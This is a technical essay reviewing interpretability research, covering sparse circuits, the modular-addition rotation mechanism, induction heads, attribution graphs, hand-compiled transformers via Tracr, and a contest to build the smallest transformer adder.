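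Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of the extra computation comes from the training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive and could be improved. Much of it comes from hardware. Graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, but a sparse model's weights are scattered among zeros and don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

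Gao and colleagues argue that even custom chips could not close the gap, because they would need extra space for wiring that can connect any number to any other. They conclude that models of this kind are unlikely to match the most capable models. A laboratory with a fixed budget would therefore get a much weaker model if it insisted on sparse weights, and Rudin's claim fails for language models built this way. The figure does not apply to every readable language model, since sparsity is only one way to constrain the weights.

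### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit justifies the drawbacks of a sparse model only if it shows what the network actually does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But on one of three tasks, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

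Drori then ran the search procedure on an absurd task that the network had never learned, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and similar units) that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but the result means that the method can also find the wrong circuit for a task the network did learn.

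This happened in a test where the network had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", to match the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can get this right by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose names differed in gender, then tested them on sentences whose names had the same gender. The full network was right on 81 per cent of these, but many of the circuits were nearly always wrong, so they must have relied on a shortcut that the network itself did not use.

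In other circuits, some units responded to different things than they had in the full network. One unit responded to male names in the full network, but to female names, with the opposite sign, after the search removed everything around it. Someone reading that circuit would have formed a clear but false idea of what the unit does in the full network.

Drori blames the search procedure, not sparse training. Drori's experiments also set removed units to zero, whereas OpenAI's set them to their average. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori came to suspect that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had around 100 nodes, a lot for such an easy task. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their own circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. Their 16-fold figure is therefore good evidence that sparse networks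 are easier to cut down, but weaker evidence that people understand them 16 times better.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Another test examines individual weights without searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and recorded where the predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. One weight in OpenAI's model, for instance, matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from".

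They checked each rule by removing the weight everywhere and restoring it only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply had to recover no more than 25 per cent. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applies would recover all the lost performance without explaining anything. The strictest version of the test also required a rule to keep working on ten new samples of text.

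| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they share an architecture and a dataset. Python is more regular than English, which may help OpenAI's model. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules, varying by up to about 30 points on a less strict test, but the order of the four models stays the same.

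By this measure, sparse training makes weights several times easier to explain, but about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable rule. Some of these may have a clear role that the rules cannot express, because a rule can mention nearby words but not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that people can account for the great majority of all the weights, since the zeros need no explanation, but the zeros also do nothing in the model.

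### Using a readable model to study an ordinary one

Sparse models need too much compute to replace dense ones, so Gao and colleagues have begun to use them to study dense models. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. A researcher can find a readable signal in the sparse model, change it, and translate that change into the dense model.

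In one trial they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second trial they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model responded less strongly. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

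This approach lets the dense model keep its performance, and the extra computation needed for readability goes into studying the model rather than running it. Studying everything a frontier model can do this way would still take too much computation for a researcher. Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse partner only on a narrow range of important tasks, which would require far less computation but leave the rest of the model unexplained.

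## Whether trained networks contain mechanisms a person can write down

Researchers have also explained mechanisms in ordinary dense networks, which nobody trained to be readable. The most complete explanation, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), is of a small transformer trained on modular addition. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. The task used 113 positions instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add.

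The network had one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. It trained on 30 per cent of the sums and soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

### Adding by rotation

A programmer would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead turns each number into a position on a circle and adds the angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle covered by one step. The attention layer and the neurons then combine the two inputs according to the standard trigonometric identities:

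cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score based on

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the score peaks when c is the correct sum.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour covers 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 6 is at 180 degrees, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The identities give the sum of 8 and 6 a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which puts it at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Candidate 2 therefore scores 1, candidate 3 scores 0.87, and candidate 8, on the opposite side of the clock from 2, scores −1.

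On a single circle with 113 positions, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network separates them by using several circles, and adding 1 moves a number by a different angle on each. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five circles, on which adding 1 moves a number 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

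### Testing the explanation on every sum

Nanda and colleagues could test this explanation unusually well because they could run the network on every possible sum. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a formula involving only one of the five circles. When they replaced those neurons' outputs with the formula's values, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

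They also deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability, so the network had no other working method.

They came closest to rebuilding the network when they replaced its final scores with a sum of five cosines, each multiplied by one fitted number. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so a one-line formula did slightly better than the trained weights. This improvement has no practical value, since the network was already almost perfect, but it means that the part of the computation missing from the formula was not helping.

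The explanation also accounted for the delay before the network improved. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network, allowing each to use only the five frequencies. The mechanism for adding by rotation formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy rose sharply. Someone watching only the test accuracy would have had no reason to keep training. The networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint.

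Nanda and colleagues still could not predict when the jump would come. They warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to small networks on this one task.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), other researchers reported that slightly different networks often solve the same problem with a second algorithm. They called this algorithm the pizza and Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock.

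The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 8 plus 6 is 2, and the point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line that runs from 1 to 7 through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. This doesn't work for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre itself. The network can handle these with another circle on which the numbers are spaced twice as far apart, so that 4 and 10 share a position.

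The algorithm a network learns changes abruptly between the two as researchers vary the network's width or the strength of its attention. Many networks contain several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm, and some learn something more complicated. A careful explanation of one network could therefore be wrong for another with nearly the same design and the same accuracy.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that single-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as the clock has positions, or 56 for a clock with 113 positions. Nanda and colleagues' transformers used between three and eight. The paper argues that one abstract algorithm nevertheless underlies all these circuits. If so, people can describe the whole family briefly, but they could not work out from that description what a particular neuron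 does.

A mechanism can also look complicated because researchers are using the wrong mathematics. When they applied their analysis of the addition networks to networks trained on modular multiplication, every frequency seemed to matter, and they took this as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the networks turn multiplication into addition by using exponents, much as a slide rule does. If numbers wrap around at 7, for example, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5, the correct answer. Once the researchers put the numbers in order of their exponents, only a few frequencies remained.

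Failing to find a short explanation is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But mathematicians had understood this way of reordering numbers for centuries, and nobody has a comparable theory of English. The arithmetic networks also store no facts about the world, so explaining them does not rebut Lillicrap and Kording's argument.

### Rebuilding curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a more realistic case because it was trained to classify photographs. *Curve Detectors* explains that researchers chose to study its curve detectors partly because they are only modestly more complex than edge filters, which almost everyone agreed existed. Artificial curves are also easy to generate for testing.

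The network builds its ten curve detectors in stages. Neurons in the first layer respond to edges, and later neurons combine the edges into lines and slight curves. Each curve detector has positive weights from line neurons at the positions where their lines would follow the curve. An arch detector, for example, would have positive weights from neurons that detect horizontal lines at the top, rising lines on the left and falling lines on the right.

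*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested this explanation by rebuilding the circuit, which contains about 50,000 weights. The researchers wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to the curve detectors, without copying the weights from InceptionV1. When they showed both versions artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, the handmade neurons responded roughly as the trained ones did. The handmade version was less robust to changes in colour and texture.

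They also put the handmade neurons into the network. According to *200 COP in MI*, a guide to open problems in the field, this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, which is strong evidence that the explanation covers the main mechanism. But "mostly" could still mean a loss of accuracy that matters to an engineer, and the missing part probably includes the messy details that help with real photographs.

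The rebuilt circuit is also a small part of the network. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* reports that InceptionV1 has 22 layers and between 5 and 6 million weights, so the circuit's 50,000 weights are about 1 per cent of the total. Early layers are probably the easiest to explain, because people already know a lot about lines and curves.

The mechanism does not seem to be unique to InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a similar circuit in a vision transformer, where colour contrasts form lines and lines form curves. This is encouraging because vision transformers use attention instead of convolutions.

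However, the ten neurons may not be the right units to describe the mechanism. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the orientations covered by the original neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats all the orientations as one continuous feature. Its method looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones, and one group covers every orientation. Part of that group's signal repeats every 180 degrees, so it records a curve's tilt but not which way the curve faces. Another part repeats every 120 degrees.

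The network seems to represent curves with waves of different frequencies, as the arithmetic network does with numbers. The ten detectors that people rebuilt are better thought of as samples from this continuous representation. The handmade copy still worked reasonably well, so a successful reconstruction doesn't prove that people have divided the mechanism up most accurately.

### How an induction head copies

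The induction head is the best-known mechanism in language models that people can describe exactly. It predicts the next token from a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Elhage, Nanda and their colleagues described it in small transformers with two attention layers.

Suppose a text reads "Zora Quill met Zora", with each word a single token. A model that has never seen the name can still predict "Quill" in two steps:

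1. In an early layer, a head at each position copies information from the token immediately before it. The position of "Quill" now also contains the information that "Zora" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the final "Zora" and looks for a position where the preceding token was also "Zora". It finds "Quill", copies it to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

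The attention layer turns match scores into proportions by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the matching position, "Quill", has a score of 4 and the other three have scores of 0, "Quill" gets 54.6 out of 57.6, or about 95 per cent, of the head's attention.

The later head needs the earlier one to do this, because the position of "Quill" initially contains no information about its neighbour. A model with a single attention layer can still learn fixed associations from training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) mentions closing brackets, which such a model can predict because an opening bracket appeared earlier. But the model must have learned that pair in training, whereas an induction head can copy a newly invented name.

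This fully describes an algorithm that a person could program in a few lines, and it has inspired new architectures. It does not fully describe the heads in a large language model, which may do several other things and rarely match tokens so neatly. Anthropic researchers argued in 2022 that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Their evidence was direct for small models without ordinary neurons, but mostly correlational for large ones.

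More complicated circuits lose more of the model's performance when researchers isolate them. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* studies how a small language model writes documentation for a Python function. If the function takes "size" and then "colour", and the documentation has just described "size", the model should name "colour" next. The researchers thought they had found most of the important steps, including one attention head that did different jobs at different points in the prompt, but their circuit on its own recovered at most half of the model's performance.

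Part of the problem is that "circuit" has no strict definition. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls it "a fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term". Researchers therefore have to decide for themselves how much of a model's performance a circuit should recover to count as an explanation.

### Tracing an answer through a large language model

Nobody could trace a commercial language model connection by connection. In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* introduced attribution graphs, which automatically map some of the steps that lead from one prompt to one answer.

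The researchers first train a second network to imitate the model's layers of ordinary neurons using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then run the model on a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. If a feature with an activation of 2 connects to another with a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to that feature's input. They discard the weakest connections and draw the rest as a graph, which a person must then interpret.

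Anthropic used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the total, while another computes that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the final digits and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but did not match the computation shown in the graph, so the graph provided information that asking the model did not.

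The researchers tested some of their graphs by changing features in the original model. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step toward finding the capital. It does not show how the model stores the capitals of the other states.

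Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

The graphs don't explain attention, which is an important gap. The method holds the attention proportions fixed at their values from the original run, so it can trace what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For "Zora Quill met Zora", a graph could show that the model copied "Quill" from the second position, but it would miss the search for the earlier "Zora", which is the interesting part of an induction head.

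Nobody has rebuilt any part of Claude from one of these graphs, and a graph doesn't contain enough information for that. Each graph covers a single prompt, and a different sum might use other features. A person could write down the general strategy of estimating the total and calculating the last digit, but would have to fill in most of the details themselves.

### What the features miss

Attribution graphs also depend on how well the auxiliary network imitates the original. *Circuit Tracing* calls the current methods for finding features imperfect but interpretable enough to make circuits worth studying. The graphs therefore include error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and these terms may contribute a lot to the answer even though people can't interpret them.

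Replacing a network's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them can make the network perform much worse. In 2024 OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation. By this measure, the features captured much of what GPT-4 had learned but missed improvements that had taken a lot of training to achieve.

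Barez and colleagues list several other problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. Retraining from a different random starting point can produce different features. In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that begin with L might not activate on "lion" because the "lion" feature already encodes the first letter. Someone who tested the general feature on a few common words could easily miss the exception.

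Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid some of these problems by splitting up the weights instead of the activations. It looks for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. A researcher can test a decomposition by removing the pieces it marks as unnecessary for an input and checking that the output stays the same. Such a decomposition would come closer to describing what the network computes, since the pieces are parts of the network itself. However, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* mainly demonstrated the method on toy networks whose mechanisms researchers already knew.

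Even when individual features are right, the parts of a network that researchers leave out can be necessary. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers kept a circuit in an image network and removed everything else. The circuit performed no better than a random set of the same number of features. When they restored the 3 or 4 per cent of other features with the strongest activations, performance almost returned to normal. Adding the same features to the random set did not improve its performance.

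The circuit therefore mattered, but it worked only alongside features that the explanation left out. Restoring randomly chosen features instead took many more of them, so the circuit depended mainly on a relatively small set of these outside features. This is better for interpretability than if every feature had mattered equally, but a researcher would still need to explain the additional features before rebuilding the mechanism.

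*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* raises the possibility that large networks are non-decomposable, meaning that each part's behaviour depends heavily on many others. Studying the parts separately would then give narrow explanations that are hard to combine. The image circuit seems to be a mild case of this. The arithmetic network is much easier to decompose, since most of its neurons handle one frequency each.

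### Explanations that fit without being true

An explanation can predict a network's answers perfectly and still describe the wrong algorithm. Sun and Toneva illustrate this with the task of deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order. Another counts how often each number appears. Both methods always give the same answer, so checking a network's answers cannot show which one it uses.

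They wrote six methods for this task by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. They also developed a score for whether two networks use the same method, which doesn't require anyone to identify the method. A program alters components of one network that don't affect its performance on the task, then compares the activations of the altered versions with those of the other network. A score of 1 means the program cannot distinguish the two sets of activations. Networks using different sorting methods scored 0.43 with each other on average, but 0.01 with networks that counted.

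Sun and Toneva also tried this on language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit to choose "Mary" and Pythia models another. The scores were consistent with this, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The smallest Pythia model in the test and one almost 20 times its size appeared to use the same method, though larger models tend to use more components to carry it out. Researchers may therefore sometimes be able to study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

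The score does not solve the more basic problem that several explanations may fit the same network. Sun and Toneva cite research showing that a circuit can fit more than one algorithm, and that the same algorithm can fit several circuits. Finding signals in a network that match a proposed algorithm is therefore necessary but not sufficient to confirm it, because a different algorithm might match too.

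People often interpret a neuron in an image network by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible, but these images can also mislead them. Researchers have shown that adding a circuit to a network can make the images show almost anything without changing the network's accuracy. This requires deliberate tampering, so it doesn't suggest that the images are usually wrong. The curve detectors are also better supported because researchers checked them using artificial curves, real photographs, the incoming weights and the handmade copy.

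Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that most current research addresses only fragments of reverse-engineering a network. Sharkey and colleagues agree that the methods need conceptual and practical improvement. Nobody has rebuilt a complete network that does a useful job, and researchers have a nearly full account of a trained model only for modular addition. Olah disagrees with Lillicrap and Kording on the factual question, and each side is right about part of the network. Training produces some mechanisms with short descriptions, including a few that people had not thought of. But when researchers run a larger network on those descriptions alone, it usually performs noticeably worse, and they have not yet been able to describe everything that makes up the difference.

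## Whether people can write the weights themselves

The researchers who set the weights of curve detectors by hand were copying a mechanism from a trained network. Someone who starts with an algorithm can instead write weights that implement it without training anything, and a computer program can do this for small algorithms.

### From a program to weights

Most of this work uses RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to match what a transformer can compute. A RASP program works on sequences with one value per token. Elementwise instructions change each value separately, as a layer of ordinary neurons does. Select-aggregate instructions move information between positions, as an attention head does. For each position, the "select" part marks which positions to draw on, and the "aggregate" part averages their values. If a position selects the first two of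 the values 10, 20 and 30, it receives 15.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. A short program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" shows how it works:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first works out which variables depend on which, and lists every value each one could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable, so the variables can't interfere with each other the way features in superposition do.

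The first line of the program becomes a layer of neurons. A neuron that responds to the "x" direction writes a 1 into the direction reserved for is_x. For the input "x a c x", the values of is_x are 1, 0, 0, 1. The other two lines become one attention head. The second line sets the weights that determine which positions the head reads from, giving the current and earlier positions equal, high scores. The third sets the weights that determine what the head copies, so that it copies is_x into the direction for frac_prevs. At the third token, the head averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3. The full output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

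The compiled network stores 14 numbers at each position, and 12 of them only represent the input. It has two attention layers and two layers of neurons, although the program needs one of each. The architecture always starts with attention, but this program needs the neurons first, so the first and last layers do nothing.

Lindner and colleagues then used gradient descent to compress the 14 numbers into fewer, leaving the rest of the weights fixed, and found that six were enough. When they compressed a program that sorts numbers, the smaller network still got almost every answer right, but its activations no longer matched the original's. Tracr had given each possible destination for a token its own direction, while the compressed network seemed to record the destination as a single number. Someone who writes weights and then trains them to be more efficient can't assume that the network still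 computes its answers the way they designed it to.

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a theorem about C-RASP, a variant of the language. A C-RASP program of depth k can define a set of strings exactly when a transformer with k layers and fixed numerical precision can recognise it. A programmer can therefore tell from the program's depth how many layers the transformer needs.

Compiling is still not a practical way to build a language model. Lindner and colleagues write that "we will likely never compile fully featured language models in Tracr". They built Tracr mainly to test interpretability tools on networks whose mechanisms people already know, and Sun and Toneva used it this way. Even for such tests, writing the programs is hard enough that other researchers had GPT-4 generate 121 of them.

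### Loops and rules

Tracr turns a function of several variables into a table with an entry for every combination of their values, so the table quickly becomes enormous as variables are added. For example, recognising 10,000 five-letter words, with one variable for each letter, takes a table of 26⁵ entries, or about 11.9 million, while a list of rules needs only one rule per word.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) uses rules of this kind in its own language and compiler. One of its programs solves SCAN, a benchmark for turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but its layers of neurons need fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

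ALTA also allows loops. The compiled network uses the same weights in every layer, so each extra layer repeats the same step. An addition program needs two more layers than there are digits in the longer number. Shaw and colleagues tested the compiled network on numbers of 1 to 50 digits, and it made no mistakes. Trained transformers usually struggle to add numbers longer than those they were trained on, so the hand-written algorithm is better than what training normally finds. But it is no better than the addition built into any programming language, and it uses far more computation.

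### A contest to build the smallest adder

In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two 10-digit numbers. One agent's network had 6,080 parameters (weights and biases) and the other's had 1,644. He then turned the task into a public contest, AdderBoard, which ranks trained and hand-coded networks separately. An entry must get at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random sums right. It must also use attention and produce its answer one digit at a time, with code that would work equally well for another task.

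The calculation within one column is easy to write as weights. Let s be the sum of the two digits and any carry from the column before. Then

carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

digit = s − 10 × carry

If s is 9 or less, both ReLU terms are 0, so the carry is 0. If s is 10 or more, the first term is 1 larger than the second, so the carry is 1. For 7 + 8 + 1 = 16, the terms are 7 and 6, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 6.

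The network also has to pair digits that have the same place value. Padding both numbers to ten digits and putting a plus sign between them keeps matching digits 11 tokens apart. Several entries use position signals that repeat every 11 tokens, so matching digits have the same signal and one attention head can find both. The head gives each digit half its attention, so 7 and 8 average to 7.5, and a later weight of 2 doubles this to 15.

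The contest's rules forbid the surrounding code from passing the carry along, so the network has to recover it from the digits it has already written. Take 78 + 85, with the answer written from the right. The units add up to 13, so the network writes 3. At the tens, it can subtract that 3 from the units' sum of 13, which leaves 10. The difference is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it did not. There was a carry, so the tens add up to 7 + 8 + 1 = 16, and the network writes 6. For the last digit, it subtracts that 6 from 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves 9. This means there is another carry, so it writes 1, and the answer is 163.

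Finally, the network has to turn a number such as 6 into a choice among ten tokens. It can give each digit d the score 2yd − d², where y is the number it has calculated. The score is a parabola in d that peaks at d = y. When y is 6, the digits 5, 6 and 7 score 35, 36 and 35.

In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a contestant called alexlitz explains another algorithm that works, which avoids carrying. One attention head weights each digit ten times as heavily as the next, so its output represents the whole sum as a single number. The network then writes the answer from the left, each time choosing the largest digit that fits into what remains. For 163 it writes 1, which leaves 63, then 6, which leaves 3. That single number needs at least 11 digits of precision, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic provides about seven, so the network runs in double precision.

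### What the records count

In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded network in the AdderBoard contest had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both got every test sum right. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), a self-published report written with Claude, describes a trained network with 57 parameters that was not listed on AdderBoard in April. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed a five-parameter adder that passes the contest's test program.

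These figures depend heavily on what counts as a parameter. The alexlitz network has 95 parameters if every nonzero weight counts, and 36 if weights that only copy a value do not. Its designer estimates that other counting conventions and some changes to the architecture could reduce the figure to about 12. AdderBoard counts a reused weight once and does not count fixed position signals. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets the same task but also counts frozen parameters and most other numbers stored in the network. Zarechnev's total of 57 excludes ten frozen values, which would count under Paradigm's rules if the network stored them.

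A designer can also hide weights in the program's code. Ganesan describes a supposed one-parameter adder whose designer had turned four other weights into constants, so strict counting gives it five parameters. Ganesan lists the earlier record as 10 parameters under strict rules, or a disputed 6. The contest is therefore good evidence that a very small transformer can add, but a difference of a few parameters between two entries may reflect only how people counted them.

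### Why training misses what people can write

Papailiopoulos explains the gap between the two tables by saying that hand-coded networks "don't need to be discoverable by SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights using small batches of examples, and it may never reach weights that solve the problem even when they exist.

The two ReLU terms in the carry formula show one reason. If a neuron's starting weights make its total negative for every training example, ReLU always outputs 0. A small change to any of the weights leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is also 0 and gradient descent never changes the weights. A large network has many other neurons it can use, but a network with only two needs both to compute the carry.

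In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu describes a design that in theory needs about ten parameters. It uses a convolution instead of attention, so it would not count as a standard transformer. Each output position combines three neighbouring columns with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. For the tens in 78 + 85, this gives 15 + 1.3 = 16.3, and the whole-number part, 16, contains both the digit and the carry. But weights in such exact proportions were hard to find by training, and some neurons could get stuck at zero. The network that did learn the task had 181 parameters.

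Even with perfect weights, Liu's design would get some sums wrong. In 9,999 + 1, the columns add up to 9, 9, 9 and 10. The thousands come to 9 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 9.99 instead of 10, because the carry starts in the ones column, outside the three-column window. Liu estimates that the design would still get 99.5 per cent of random sums right, above the contest's 99 per cent threshold.

Long carries are rare in training data. A carry passes through a column only if that column's digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in one random column out of ten, so it passes through five columns in a row only once in 100,000 times. Zarechnev therefore filled much of the early training with sums that need many carries, then phased them out on a fixed schedule. About one in ten training runs had learned to add with an earlier version of this method. All three runs with the new version learned to add, on a network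 with one parameter fewer.

Zarechnev also studied each trained network to decide what to remove next. In one version, training had placed the ten digits along an ellipse whose two widths differed by only 0.5 per cent. Zarechnev replaced the ellipse with a circle, which saved a parameter. Other simplifications failed on larger networks and later worked on smaller ones.

Zarechnev's trained network is 1.43 times the size of a hand-coded network with 40 parameters, a difference he attributes to training without knowing the solution. It is 5.7 times the size of the 10-parameter network in the April table. Neither ratio is fixed, because a network's failure to learn something may only mean that nobody has found the right way to train it. Early contestants noticed that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters, but other people then trained networks less than a tenth of that size by changing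 the architecture and the training data.

Shaw and colleagues used parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, to separate what a transformer can represent from what it learns. One of their programs moves along the string, one position per layer, and flips a bit whenever it reaches a one. It needs seven rules and works on strings of any length. Another counts all the ones at once, then looks up whether the count is odd. It needs 31 rules for the training strings, which had up to 20 digits.

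Transformers trained only on the correct answers behaved like the counting program. They worked on some longer strings but failed on those with 21 or more ones, because no training example had that many. Shaw and colleagues instead trained the layers of neurons to reproduce every intermediate step of the seven-rule program, with the other weights already compiled. This network worked on the longer strings too. Someone who has a good algorithm can therefore use it to train a network, though there is little reason to want a network for parity.

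The hand-written program for SCAN can need up to 512 layers, so Shaw and colleagues trained transformers with as many as 256 layers to read the command and 256 to write the actions. These transformers still did poorly on the hardest test commands, while the compiled program got every one right.

The smallest adders are good at addition only because their designers left out everything else. The position signals that repeat every 11 tokens would line up the wrong digits in two 12-digit numbers, since matching digits would be 13 tokens apart. People also can't use what they learn from removing an adder's eleventh parameter to make a language model smaller, because an adder has no facts to store.

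### Putting an algorithm into a trained model

A person could instead write one algorithm and add it to a model that has learned everything else from data. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried this with GPT-2-large, an older language model, in *Tracr-Injection*. They compiled RASP programs for adding numbers, counting how often "x" appears, and checking whether each of several kinds of bracket balances.

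They did not paste the compiled weights into GPT-2. They gave it further training that minimised the sum of three losses:

L = L_task + L_algorithm + L_text

The first loss measures wrong answers on the task. The second compares GPT-2 with the compiled network layer by layer. A linear map reduces GPT-2's activations to the size of the compiled network's, and the loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 0 when they point the same way. The third measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary text have drifted from the original GPT-2's. During training, Vergara-Browne and Soto also swapped the rest of GPT-2's activations between examples, to make the model rely on the variables they had put in.

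They compared the result with a model that had learned the tasks from examples alone:

| Test | With the compiled algorithm | Examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, as in training | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, as in training | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Brackets, as in training | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
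| Brackets, nearly balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |

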